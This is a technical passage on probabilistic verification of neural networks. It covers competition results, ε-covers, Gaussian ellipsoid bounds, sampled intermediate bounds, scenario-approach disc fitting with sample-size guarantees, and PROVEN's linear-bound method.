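The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has measured progress every year since 2020. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the best tools were converging on GPU-based linear bound propagation combined with branch and bound. That year's winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in the main track, proving safety in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082. The two largest networks in that track had 67 and 68 million parameters but took only two and five inputs. The image classifiers had at most 7.4 million parameters.

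α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026, when the main track had grown to 3,373 problems. Second place went to Vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University had created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track now included VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its problems range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 pixel values, so a network's size alone says little about how hard a property is to verify.

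In the 2025 competition, the tool SobolBox estimated output ranges from sampled points instead of enclosing them, and 55 of its answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had no such answers. Kaulen and colleagues also found that, because of rounding, some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. The theorems about supersets assume exact arithmetic, and only some verifiers, such as PyRAT in its processor-only mode, account for rounding errors.

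### From a superset to an ε-cover

None of these methods uses the probabilities of the inputs. With Gaussian noise they do not even have a bounded input set to start from. The remedy is to leave out unlikely inputs first. Choose a region E with P(X ∈ E) ≥ 1 − ε, and let C be any set that contains every output the network produces from E. Whenever X falls in E, Y falls in C, so

P(Y ∈ C) ≥ P(X ∈ E) ≥ 1 − ε

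and C is an ε-cover. The ε-cover bound then gives r̂(C) ≤ r̄(ε). Any superset method can supply C.

The argument uses no samples, so there is no δ and the guarantee holds with certainty. It is also stronger than an ε-cover bound has to be, because if r̂(C) ≥ 0, even an adversary choosing inputs from E cannot cause an unsafe output. However, finding E requires knowing enough about the distribution of X.

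The choice of E matters a lot. In the two-neuron example, this construction gives the half-plane y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1.81 if E is the set of inputs whose outputs satisfy that inequality. But finding this E took an exact analysis of the network. In practice, E is usually a standard shape around the mean, chosen without regard to which inputs are unsafe.

### A Gaussian ellipsoid carried through the network

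*Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) takes E to be an ellipsoid. If X is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the squared distance (X − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(X − μ) follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are inputs. The points whose squared distance from μ is at most the 95% quantile of that distribution form an ellipsoid that contains X with probability 0.95. If only the mean and covariance are known, Chebyshev's inequality gives a larger ellipsoid that contains X with probability at least 0.95, whatever its distribution.

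The method next looks for an ellipsoid that contains the network's outputs. For one hidden layer, with weighted sums z and ReLU outputs y, it combines three kinds of quadratic expression.

1. The first is nonnegative whenever x lies in the input ellipsoid.
2. The second kind encodes the facts y ≥ z, y ≥ 0 and y² = zy for each unit, along with (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≤ (yᵢ − yⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ) for each pair of units. The last inequality holds because a ReLU never rises more steeply than its input.
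3. The third expression is at most zero exactly when the network's output lies in a candidate output ellipsoid.

The solver looks for weights on the first two kinds that make the sum of all three at most zero for every value of x and y. For inputs in the ellipsoid and true ReLU outputs, the first two terms are nonnegative, so the third must be at most zero, and the output lies in the candidate ellipsoid. The requirement on the sum amounts to a matrix inequality, and a standard algebraic step makes it linear in the unknowns. A semidefinite program can then search over the weights and candidate ellipsoids together and return the ellipsoid with the smallest volume.

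This method is loose because the quadratic facts allow behaviour that the ReLU doesn't have, as in the small layer above, and because the output set has to fit inside an ellipsoid. The method also minimizes the ellipsoid's volume, which helps localize the outputs but doesn't necessarily help certify safety. The smallest ellipsoid may reach into the unsafe region where a larger one would not, as with the smallest disc around the two-neuron network's outputs. Fazlyab and colleagues also state the problem that certification requires, finding the largest probability whose ellipsoid maps entirely into the safe set, but they omit the details as a straightforward extension.

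Their experiment used random networks with two Gaussian inputs, two outputs and 10, 30 or 50 hidden units. They plotted the 95% output ellipsoid against 10,000 sampled outputs and against the exact image of the input ellipsoid. Anderson and Sojoudi object that tests on such small, single-layer networks don't show whether the method scales to realistic ones. Using only two inputs also hides another problem that a better solver wouldn't fix.

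### What the ball costs in many dimensions

Suppose the safety level is simply a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x + b, and the noise in each input is independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The ellipsoid is then a ball around μ. Since the function is linear, there are no ReLUs to relax, and its minimum over the ball is exact:

lowest level over the ball = w·μ + b − Rσ‖w‖

Here R is the radius of the ball in standard deviations and ‖w‖ is the length of the vector w. The safety level itself is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ‖w‖. Its true 5% quantile, which is r̄(0.05), is therefore

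r̄(0.05) = w·μ + b − 1.645σ‖w‖

For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, the ball needs a radius of about 29.2. The bound therefore subtracts 29.2σ‖w‖, where 1.645σ‖w‖ would be enough. If the clean image has a safety level of 10 and ‖w‖ = 1, the ball certifies noise with σ up to 0.34, but the network is safe with probability at least 0.95 for σ up to 6.1.

| Independent Gaussian inputs | Radius of the 95% ball, in σ | Ratio to 1.645 |
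|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 1.5 |
| 784 (MNIST) | 29.2 | 18 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 56.6 | 34 |

The squared distance between a noisy image and the clean one is a sum of 784 terms that average σ² each, so the distance is typically about 28σ. A ball around the clean image needs a radius of about 29.2σ to contain 95% of the noisy images. It then also contains the point 29.2σ away in the least safe direction, although Gaussian noise moves an image that far in any given direction with a probability of only about 10⁻¹⁸⁶. The bound therefore holds with a probability well above the requested 0.95, which leaves the 5% tolerance almost entirely unused.

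Other standard regions have the same weakness. If only the mean and covariance are known, Chebyshev's inequality requires a radius of 125σ. A box that contains the noisy image with probability 0.95 extends about 4σ in each coordinate, so its lowest safety level is below the level at its center by 4σ times the sum of the absolute weights. If only one pixel has nonzero weight, this reduction is just 4σ‖w‖, which is excellent. If all 784 pixels have equal weight, it is about 112σ‖w‖, far worse than the ball's.

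A half-space perpendicular to w would give the exact quantile in this linear case, but for a deep network the least safe direction is unknown and varies with the input. Later sections cover two approaches that make better use of the probabilities. PROVEN computes the distribution of a linear lower bound on the safety level under the noise. Other verifiers split the input space and add up the probabilities of the pieces they prove safe.

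### Sampled intermediate bounds

In the toy network, the loose upper end of one intermediate interval caused most of CROWN's slack. PT-LiRPA, a method by Marzari and colleagues, tightens such intervals by sampling. It draws inputs uniformly from the input region, records the lowest and highest weighted sum at each unit, and uses these values as l and u in the ordinary backward pass.

With 10,000 samples, the bound for the toy network rises from −42 to −34.4, close to the true minimum of −33. The new bound is slightly above the −34.6 that the exact intermediate intervals give, because a sampled interval always lies inside the true one. But a unit's sum can then fall outside the sampled interval [l, u], where the upper line runs below the ReLU and no longer bounds it. Worse, if all the sampled sums at a unit are positive, the method treats the unit as always active.

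The gains are considerable on larger networks. Marzari and colleagues measured the largest change to every pixel that each method could certify, averaged over ten test images. For an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 units each, it rose from 0.031 with CROWN to 0.067 with PT-LiRPA. For a five-layer CIFAR-10 network, it rose from 0.0024 to 0.0087, a factor of 3.6. The gain shrinks when the underlying verifier is tighter, but it was still a factor of at least 1.5 for the recent variants they tried on one MNIST network.

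They also added the sampled bounds to α,β-CROWN and ran it on four sets of problems from VNN-COMP:

| Benchmark | Problems | Unsolved, guaranteed bounds | Unsolved, sampled bounds | Time, guaranteed | Time, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 45 | 0 | 0 | 26 s | 16 s |
| TLLVerifyBench | 32 | 0 | 0 | 90 s | 92 s |
| CIFAR-10 with brightness distortions | 72 | 2 | 0 | 1,554 s | 409 s |
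| TinyImageNet | 24 | 6 | 0 | 1,430 s | 426 s |

PT-LiRPA classified all eight previously unsolved problems as safe. The guaranteed verifier had not resolved any of them, so these answers are unconfirmed.

The method has two guarantees, and the weaker one follows from a 1942 result by Samuel Wilks on how much of a population lies between the extremes of a sample. Under this guarantee, the final bound defines an ε-cover with confidence 1 − δ when the input is uniform on the region. For a single unit, the stated sample size is ln δ / ln(1 − ε), or 4,603 samples for ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. But this formula applies only to a one-sided bound. With that many samples, an interval with two sampled ends has about a 94% probability of reaching the required coverage. Raising that probability to 99% takes about 6,600 samples.

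This kind of guarantee also doesn't require linear bounds. One can run the network on 4,603 inputs and take the lowest safety level, which is a valid bound with the same ε and δ. In the toy network, this bound would have about a 99% probability of lying between −33 (the true minimum) and −31.5, so it would be higher than the −34.4 from the linear bounds.

The stronger guarantee is meant to cover every input in the region. It requires widening each sampled interval by a margin. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample, gives this margin from the gap between the interval's two most extreme samples. With the wider intervals, the toy network's bound becomes −34.9. If each end of an interval fails with probability at most p, all the intervals of a network with m units hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − 2mp.

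This reasoning assumes that the extremes of the samples follow their theoretical limiting distribution, which no finite sample can guarantee. When Marzari and colleagues applied the correction directly to the toy network's output, it gave an upper end of 18.83, just below the true maximum of 18.86. The value of p must also be very small. For a network with 1,000 units, 99% confidence requires p ≤ 0.000005, but some of their margin measurements use p = 0.01, which makes 1 − 2mp negative in any network with more than 50 units.

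Marzari and colleagues say their benchmark results give up 0.01% of confidence, but the confidence level they report is at least 99%, which allows a failure probability of up to 1%. Interval and CROWN bounds have no such failure probability, so their enclosures are guaranteed to be supersets of the output set, while PT-LiRPA's are not. PT-LiRPA's input region is still the full box, with every point counted as equally likely.

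## Discs fitted to samples of a network-controlled system

Another way to get an ε-cover is to run the network on random inputs and fit a convex set to the outputs. Anderson and Sojoudi developed this method, and it also produced the sampled discs for the two-neuron network. It doesn't use the network's weights, so it works for anything a computer can simulate. Their main example is a system of ten connected nodes controlled by a neural network.

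### From a class of sets to a scenario program

Searching over all subsets of the output space is hopeless, so the user first picks a class of sets that a list θ of p numbers can describe. For discs in the plane, θ contains the two coordinates of the centre and the radius, so p = 3. Let h(θ) be the set with parameters θ, and r̂(θ) its lowest safety level. Ideally, one would solve

maximize r̂(θ) − λv(θ)
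subject to P(f(X) ∈ h(θ)) ≥ 1 − ε

Here v is a nonnegative convex function that grows with the size of the set, such as the squared radius, and λ ≥ 0 is the weight on this size penalty. With λ = 0, the objective depends only on certification. As λ grows, the solution approaches the smallest ε-cover in the class, which is the set that Devonport and Arcak's method is designed to find.

The second line is a chance constraint, which is a requirement on a probability. It is hard to handle because the distribution of the output is unknown and the parameters that satisfy the constraint need not form a convex set. Suppose the output is a single number that equals −10, 0 or 10 with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and let ε = 0.1. The intervals [−10, 0] and [0, 10] are both allowed because each contains the output with probability 0.9. Averaging their centres and radii gives [−5, 5], which is not allowed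 because it contains the output with probability only 0.8. A search that moves between allowed intervals in small steps can therefore get stuck.

The scenario approach, which Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, helped to found, replaces the chance constraint with samples. Draw N independent inputs x₁, ..., x_N, run the network on each to get outputs y₁, ..., y_N, and solve the scenario program

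maximize r̂(θ) − λv(θ)
subject to yⱼ ∈ h(θ) for j = 1, ..., N

This removes the difficulty in the example. If two intervals both contain a sampled number, so does the interval whose centre and radius are the averages of theirs.

### When the program is convex

In a convex program every local optimum is a global one, and standard solvers find it quickly. The guarantee below also depends on convexity. Anderson and Sojoudi prove that the scenario program is convex under three conditions:

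- The allowed values of θ satisfy a list of convex inequalities.
- For each fixed output y, the statement "y lies in h(θ)" is also a list of convex inequalities in θ.
- The function h, which turns parameters into sets, is a concave set-valued function.

The last condition, that h is concave, means that for any two parameter lists θ₁ and θ₂, the set described by their average lies inside the average of the sets h(θ₁) and h(θ₂). The average of two sets consists of the midpoints of all segments that join a point of one to a point of the other. The inclusion must also hold for weighted averages.

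The condition makes r̂ concave because the safety level is affine. The lowest safety level over the averaged set equals the average of the lowest levels over the two original sets, and no subset of the averaged set can have a lower one. So r̂ at the averaged parameters is at least the average of r̂(θ₁) and r̂(θ₂). Subtracting the convex penalty λv leaves a concave objective, as a convex maximization problem requires.

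Discs described by their centre and radius meet the condition exactly. The average of a disc of radius 1 and a disc of radius 3 is a disc of radius 2, centred halfway between them. If the parameters are instead the centre and the *squared* radius, the squares 1 and 9 average to 5, which gives a radius of about 2.24, so the new disc extends beyond the averaged one. The program is then no longer convex, even though the class contains the same discs. Ellipses of free shape fail in a similar way when they are described, as usual, as the points y with ‖Ay − c‖ ≤ 1 for a matrix A and a vector c. In their 2020 preprint, Anderson and Sojoudi use ellipses of one fixed shape and vary only the centre and size, which satisfies all three conditions.

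For balls, r̂ has a simple formula. Let the ball have centre ȳ and radius r, measured in any norm.

1. Every point of the ball has the form y = ȳ + rz, where ‖z‖ ≤ 1.
2. Its safety level is a·ȳ + b + r(a·z).
3. The lowest value of a·z over the unit ball is −‖a‖*, where ‖a‖* is the dual norm of a, defined as the highest value of a·z over the same ball.

Hence

r̂ = a·ȳ − r‖a‖* + b

The dual norm is the Euclidean length of a for round balls and the sum of the absolute values of a's entries for cubes. In both cases, r̂ is affine in the centre and radius, and the constraint ‖yⱼ − ȳ‖ ≤ r is convex in them.

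### How many samples are enough

Suppose the scenario program is convex and has a solution θ*. If

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + p)

then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the samples, h(θ*) is an ε-cover, and therefore r̂(θ*) ≤ r̄(ε). The sample size comes from Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, and it is still in use. *From Global to Local* (2026), for example, applies it to the verification of learned reachability.

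The formula doesn't depend on the network's size or the number of its inputs, whereas the Gaussian ball of the previous section gave looser bounds with every added pixel. The number of outputs does matter, because a ball in n dimensions has n + 1 parameters.

A short counting argument explains why a finite sample can say anything about outputs nobody has seen.

1. Say that a sample supports the solution if removing it changes the fitted set. A convex program with p variables has at most p supporting samples. Two or three points hold the smallest disc around a cloud of points in place, for instance, and deleting any of the others has no effect.
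2. Choose p of the N samples before looking at their values, and fit a set to these alone. If this set misses a fresh output with probability above ε, the other N − p samples all land inside it with probability below (1 − ε)^(N−p).
3. The final set can be bad only if this happens for some choice of p samples. The failure probability is therefore at most the number of ways to choose p samples out of N, multiplied by (1 − ε)^(N−p).

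With ε = 0.05, δ = 10⁻⁵ and p = 3, the formula gives N = 581. There are about 32.5 million ways to choose three samples out of 581, and 0.95⁵⁷⁸ is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³. Multiplying the two shows that the failure probability is at most 4.3 × 10⁻⁶, which is below δ, so the counting argument alone is enough here.

It can also fail badly. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, consider the smallest disc around 1,650 points and ask whether it contains at least 99% of the probability. Counting bounds the failure probability by 48.4, which is useless. Their own theorem gives about 10⁻⁵, using the bound

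C(N, 0)(1 − ε)^N + C(N, 1)ε(1 − ε)^(N−1) + ... + C(N, p − 1)ε^(p−1)(1 − ε)^(N−p+1)

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. This is the probability that an event of probability ε happens fewer than p times in N independent trials.

The proof begins with problems in which exactly p samples always support the solution. Let α be the probability that a set fitted to p samples misses a fresh output. Among m samples, exactly one group of p supports the solution, and every group is equally likely to be that one. So the number of groups times the average of (1 − α)^(m−p) must equal 1 for every m from p upwards. The only distribution that satisfies this is the one in which α is below t with probability t^p, for any t between 0 and 1. This distribution is the same for every such problem, whatever the network or the noise, and integrating over the values of α above ε gives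 the binomial expression. For all other convex programs, including those that fit discs, Campi and Garatti prove that the expression is an upper bound.

The formula for N is a simplified version of this result and gives a larger sample size than necessary. For discs at ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the binomial bound requires only 324 samples. With the full 581, the bound on the failure probability is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹. According to Campi and Garatti's table, 581 samples are also enough for a class with ten parameters at the same ε and δ, so an experiment planned for discs could have used a much richer class without more samples.

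### A controller that loses its connections

Each of the ten nodes in Anderson and Sojoudi's system has a state, which is a number that changes over time, and a control input. The states evolve for 20 steps according to x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), with fixed matrices A and B. The nodes exchange information only along the edges of a graph, which a matrix S records. The controller is a graph neural network, meaning that each node combines its own values with those of its neighbours:

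u = (I + S + S²) max(0, ½(I + S + S²)x)

Each multiplication by S passes values along one edge, so a node's control input can depend on states up to four edges away.

Before each run, every edge drops out of the controller's copy of the graph with probability 0.2, and the dropped edges stay missing for all 20 steps. The random input X is this damaged graph, and the output Y is the final state of nodes 1 and 2. Each evaluation of f runs a whole simulation, in which the neural network computes the controls at every step. Every run starts from the same initial state, so the certificate covers only that starting point. It also covers only the final state, so it does not rule out node 1 leaving the safe range earlier and returning.

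The output is safe if node 1 ends at −0.05 or higher, which makes the safety level x₁(20) + 0.05. Anderson and Sojoudi set ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁵, simulated 581 damaged graphs, and fitted three discs to the same 581 outputs with the squared radius as the penalty v. Each fit took about 15 seconds on a laptop. The lowest safety levels were:

- 0.0058 for λ = 0
- 0.0054 for λ = 1
- −0.0061 for λ = 100

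The discs for λ = 0 and λ = 1 both certify that the safety level is at least 0.005 with probability at least 0.95. The disc for λ = 100 does not certify a safety level.

For λ = 0, the disc's lowest safety level, 0.0058, is also the lowest among the 581 samples, and the worst sampled run left node 1 at about −0.044. The disc's level cannot exceed the lowest sampled one because the disc must contain every sample. A large enough disc reaches this limit by touching the lowest sample from the safe side and curving away from the boundary gently enough to contain all the others. Every larger disc that touches the same point does equally well, and nothing in the objective favours a small one, so Anderson and Sojoudi's plot shows an enormous disc for λ = 0. Campi and Garatti break such ties by choosing the solution whose parameters have the smallest norm, which preserves the guarantee.

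Raising the penalty λ from 0 to 1 removes most of this excess and lowers the bound by only 0.0004. At λ = 100, size dominates the fit. The disc fits the samples more tightly overall, but it curves more sharply and extends about 0.012 beyond the lowest sample, past the boundary of the safe set.

### Choosing λ

Anderson and Sojoudi ran the same comparison on two ordinary networks, each with two outputs and 291 samples. One uses the smooth activation function tanh. The other is a ReLU network with hidden layers of 35 and 30 units, and they fitted ellipses to its samples.

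| System | λ = 0 | Smaller positive λ | Larger λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network controller | 0.0058 | 0.0054 (λ = 1) | −0.0061 (λ = 100) |
| tanh network | 0.423 | 0.419 (λ = 0.001) | −1.107 (λ = 1) |
| ReLU network, ellipses | 42.7190 | 42.7101 (λ = 0.0001) | 42.4788 (λ = 1) |

Setting λ = 1 worsens the result by 0.0004 for the controller, 1.53 for the tanh network and 0.24 for the ReLU network. One reason is that the right λ depends on the scale of the outputs. Multiplying all outputs and the constant b by 10 multiplies r̂ by 10 but the squared radius by 100, so λ has to shrink by a factor of 10 to give an equivalent solution. A value that works for one network is therefore little help in choosing one for another. Anderson and Sojoudi leave the best choice of λ as an open problem.

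As in the two-neuron example, a disc that fits the outputs tightly can fail to certify them. Cutting the disc largely removes this conflict. If the compact disc for λ = 100 is cut off along the line through the lowest sample, parallel to the boundary of the safe set, the resulting set is even smaller, still contains every sample, and has a lowest safety level of 0.0058. The position of the line adds one parameter to the disc's three, and the combined program is still convex. With four parameters, the formula requires 621 samples, but the binomial bound allows ten parameters with 581. So the cut disc is a 0.05-cover with the confidence that Anderson and Sojoudi asked for, and it both localizes and certifies the outputs.

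A recent theorem covers the general case of fitting a set for one purpose and later using the same data to check another property. Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, count the samples that support the fitted set, add any others that lack the second property, and convert the total into an upper bound on the probability that a fresh sample lacks it. The disc for λ = 100 has at most three supporting samples, and none of the 581 outputs was unsafe, so the total is at most three. With δ = 10⁻⁵, a total of three gives a bound of about 0.037. One could therefore have fitted the compact disc first and then shown, without new simulations, that the controller is safe with probability above 0.96.

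### Safe sets with several faces

Many safe sets have more than one flat face. In a second version of the experiment, node 1 had to end between −0.05 and 0, which gives two half-spaces. Anderson and Sojoudi fit a disc for each face separately, using half the tolerance and half the failure probability, ε/2 = 0.025 and δ/2 = 5 × 10⁻⁶. This requires 1,217 samples per face. With probability at least 1 − δ, both discs are 0.025-covers, which makes their intersection a 0.05-cover. Some samples may lie outside the intersection, because each disc only has to contain the samples for its own face.

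They again obtained certificates for λ = 0 and λ = 1 but not for λ = 100, where both discs crossed into the unsafe region. More surprisingly, the intersection for λ = 100 was in a sense a looser fit than the one for λ = 1, even though a larger λ penalizes disc size more heavily. The reason is probably geometric. With a small λ, each disc lies close to the outputs on the side of its own face and bulges far out on the other side, so the two discs overlap in a narrow lens. With a large λ, both discs approach the smallest disc around the outputs, so they nearly coincide and intersecting them removes very little.

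For n faces, this procedure needs (2n/ε)(ln(n/δ) + p) samples per face. Anderson and Sojoudi draw a new batch for each face, so the total grows like n² log n, which they warn may become prohibitive. They suggest replacing the safe set with a polyhedron inside it that has fewer faces.

Most of this cost is avoidable, however. The probability that at least one disc fails is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. One batch can therefore serve all the faces. An even cheaper option is to fit all n sets in a single program that maximizes the sum of their objectives and requires every sample to lie in every set. Each set's parameters appear only in its own terms, so for a given batch of samples the solution is the same as if one had fitted the sets separately. But the theorem now applies to the intersection directly, with np parameters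 and no need to divide ε or δ:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + np)

The table gives the resulting sample sizes for ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The nine-face case corresponds to a ten-class classifier.

| Safe set and class | New batch for each face, total | One shared batch | Single program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two faces, discs (p = 3) | 2,434 | 1,217 | 701 |
| Nine faces, balls in ten dimensions (p = 11) | 80,064 | 8,896 | 4,421 |

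### Dependent samples

Dependence between the samples can invalidate the guarantee even if the input distribution never changes. In the controller experiment, each sample is a separate simulation with a newly drawn graph. If the samples were instead 581 successive states of one running system, each state would resemble the one before, and the data would contain far less information than 581 independent samples.

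In an extreme case, a faulty program might simulate only 58 different graphs and record each result about ten times, giving 581 outputs. The fitted disc is then the same as for 58 samples, for which the binomial bound on the failure probability is 0.44, instead of 6 × 10⁻¹¹ for 581 independent samples. Someone who expects a few repeated values might not notice the error in the list of outputs. *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (2023) extends scenario guarantees to dependent samples.

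Anderson and Sojoudi point out that independent sampling also rules out simulating certain cases more often to save time. If an engineer ran extra simulations of the edge losses they suspected were especially dangerous, the samples would no longer represent the damage that occurs in practice.

### Choices made after seeing the data

The theorem covers one program that the user specifies in advance. Anyone who fits discs for k values of λ and keeps the most convenient one is relying on all k fits at once. Each fit fails with probability at most δ, so all k succeed with probability at least 1 − kδ. *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Parametric Optimization Problems* (2025) criticizes an earlier method for the same linear loss of confidence when users try many candidate values.

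For a finite list of k values, the correction requires few extra samples. Replacing δ by δ/k adds (2/ε) ln k samples, so covering the three values in the controller experiment would take 625 samples instead of 581. The experiment needed no extra samples, because its failure probability was 6 × 10⁻¹¹ per fit, and one could try 100,000 values of λ and still keep the total below 10⁻⁵.

Fitting the class of sets itself to the data is a more serious problem. In the ReLU experiment of the 2020 preprint, Anderson and Sojoudi set the shape of their ellipses from the covariance of the 291 outputs. They then fitted the centre and size to the same outputs and applied the formula with p = 3. But the shape also depends on the data, and because it can vary continuously, there is no finite number of candidates to divide δ by. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this fit as it stands, although the safety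 levels near 42 leave a large margin. Estimating the covariance from a separate batch of outputs would make the theorem apply.

A fresh batch of outputs can also test a set after any amount of tuning. If the set misses the output with probability above 0.05, the chance that 225 new outputs all land inside it is less than 10⁻⁵, so 225 successes in a row certify the set as a 0.05-cover. However, a single miss makes the test fail, even if the set is a 0.05-cover.

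### Unsafe samples and simple shapes

As in the two-neuron example, a single unsafe sample makes the bound negative. *A Theory of the Risk for Optimization with Relaxation* (2020) studies a version of the scenario program in which samples may violate their constraints for a penalty, and a parameter ρ balances these violations against the original objective. Applied to discs, this would let a few bad outputs stay outside the disc. The user would then learn ε only after solving the program, since it depends on how many samples lie outside the disc or on its boundary. *Scen-Opt* (2026) is a software toolbox for such calculations that bounds the risk of a scenario optimization solution without additional samples.

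A ball around a line segment reaches far beyond it, like the disc in the first section, and enlarging the ball to certify safety is especially wasteful when there are many outputs. Suppose that a classifier has ten outputs, that a has length 1, and that noise moves the output vector up to 10 in either direction along a line where the safety level is exactly 1. The smallest ball around this segment has radius 10, so its lowest safety level is −9. Raising that level to 0.5 takes a ball of radius about 100, whose volume in ten dimensions is about ten billion times that of the smallest ball. The larger ball certifies the network but is too large to show usefully where the outputs are. The penalty λ only selects a compromise between these two balls, and no value of λ makes a ball thin.

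A class with more parameters can follow the outputs more closely, and each extra parameter requires only 2/ε more samples, or 40 at ε = 0.05. However, convexity limits the choice of class. For nonconvex scenario programs, the number of supporting samples can exceed p, so the formula no longer gives a sample size in advance. *Data-Driven Scenario Optimization for Automated Controller Tuning with Probabilistic Performance Guarantees* (2020) solves such a program first and calculates the guarantee afterwards, so the user may find that the samples were too few for the ε they wanted.

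## The lowest sampled safety level on image classifiers

If only certification matters, half-spaces can replace the oversized balls. The scenario program then reduces to running the network on N random inputs and taking the lowest safety level among the outputs. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020) proposed this rule for classifiers in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*.

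### From half-spaces to a minimum

Let the surrogate set be the half-space of all y with c·y + d ≥ 0, where the weights c and the constant d are free, and let the size penalty λ be zero.

1. If c is not a positive multiple of a, the half-space contains points with arbitrarily low safety levels. A tilted boundary, for example, cuts across the boundary of the safe set and runs ever deeper into the unsafe region.
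2. The remaining half-spaces have the form s(y) ≥ r, and the lowest safety level in such a set is r.
3. The half-space must contain every sample, so r cannot exceed any of the sampled safety levels. The best choice is therefore

r̂ = min { s(y₁), ..., s(y_N) }

Anderson and Sojoudi derive the same formula from the duality theory of linear programming.

No other shape gives a higher bound from the same samples, because any set that contains all the samples contains the least safe one, as the discs did in the controller experiment. Richer shapes locate the outputs more precisely but require more samples. For a classifier with ten outputs at ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the general theorem requires 45,026 samples for balls and 25,026 for the single number r.

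The rule also works when the safety level is not affine, because it only compares sampled values. For a ten-class network, the safety level s can be the score of the correct class minus the highest of the other nine scores. One batch of samples covers all nine other classes without dividing ε or δ among them. At ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁵, 225 samples are enough, whereas fitting nine balls in a single program took 4,421.

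### The exact sample size

For this rule, a short argument replaces the general theorem. The bound is wrong only if the lowest sampled level is above r̄(ε).

1. By the definition of r̄(ε), every r above it satisfies P(s(Y) ≥ r) < 1 − ε. Letting r fall towards r̄(ε) gives P(s(Y) > r̄(ε)) ≤ 1 − ε.
2. The lowest sampled level is above r̄(ε) only if all N sampled levels are. Since the samples are independent, this has probability at most (1 − ε)^N.
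3. The bound therefore holds with confidence 1 − δ if (1 − ε)^N ≤ δ, which means

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

If the safety level has a continuous distribution, the probability in step 2 is exactly (1 − ε)^N, so no smaller sample will do. Anderson and Sojoudi use the general theorem with one parameter, which more than doubles the number of samples. For δ = 10⁻⁵:

| Tolerance ε | Exact sample size | General theorem |
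|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 11,508 | 25,026 |
| 0.1 | 110 | 251 |
| 0.25 | 41 | 101 |

The extra samples raise the confidence, but they also tend to lower the bound, since adding samples can never raise a minimum. If the safety level has a continuous distribution, the probability that a new output falls below the sampled minimum is on average 1/(N + 1). For 101 samples this is about 1%, compared with the 25% the user was willing to accept.

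A simulation by Anderson and Sojoudi confirms that most of the tolerance is unused. They took the largest noise level their method could certify at ε = 0.25 for each of five MNIST networks, and ran the networks on more than 48,000 fresh noisy images. The rival class scored higher on only 0.1% to 0.3% of the images.

The rule extends to noise whose distribution is uncertain, as long as it is one of a few known candidates. One draws a batch from each candidate and takes the lowest level overall. This level is a valid bound with confidence 1 − δ, because the batch from the true distribution already gives such a bound and the overall minimum is no higher. Anderson and Sojoudi divide δ by the number of candidates, which isn't necessary.

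### How PROVEN turns linear bounds into probabilities

The main competitor in these experiments is PROVEN, which uses the network's weights instead of samples. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, start from the linear bounds that CROWN and similar methods compute. For noise that changes each pixel by at most ρ, such a method finds weights A and a constant d with

margin(x) ≥ A·x + d for every x in the noise box

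Whenever the right-hand side is positive, so is the margin. Hence

P(margin(X) > 0) ≥ P(A·X + d > 0)

The probability on the right involves only a weighted sum of the pixels. If the noise is Gaussian, the sum is Gaussian too, and its distribution has a simple formula. If the noise in each pixel is independent, symmetric and at most ρ in size, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent variables, gives

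P(A·X + d > 0) ≥ 1 − exp(−μ² / (2ρ²‖A‖²))

where μ is the value of A·x + d at the clean image, and must be positive. The same inequality gives a lower bound on the probabilistic robustness level:

r̄(ε) ≥ μ − ρ‖A‖√(2 ln(1/ε))

A worst-case bound would subtract ρ times the sum of the absolute weights. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image have the same weight w > 0, the worst case subtracts 784ρw, while PROVEN at ε = 0.001 subtracts about 104ρw. PROVEN does not use sampling, so its guarantee has no δ.

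But PROVEN's linear bound has to hold everywhere in the noise box, including corners that random noise almost never reaches. As the box grows, the bound becomes looser, until even its value at the clean image is negative. In Weng and colleagues' results for an MNIST network with two layers of 20 units, the largest certified radius ρ was 0.0275 in the worst case and 0.0491 when the prediction had to hold with probability 99.99%. Lowering the required probability to 5% raised the radius only to 0.0531. With four layers of 1,024 units, the same change raised it from 0.01288 to 0.01295. If the noise limited PROVEN, lowering the required probability this far would have raised the radius much more.

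Another weakness of the Gaussian version is that the noise can leave the box in which the linear bound is valid. Weng and colleagues set the standard deviation to at most ρ/3 so that 99.7% of the noise stays inside, but that figure applies to a single pixel. With independent noise at this maximum, the probability that all 784 pixels of an MNIST image stay inside is only about 12%, so the stated guarantee doesn't follow. The experiments below use uniform noise, which never leaves the box.

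### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

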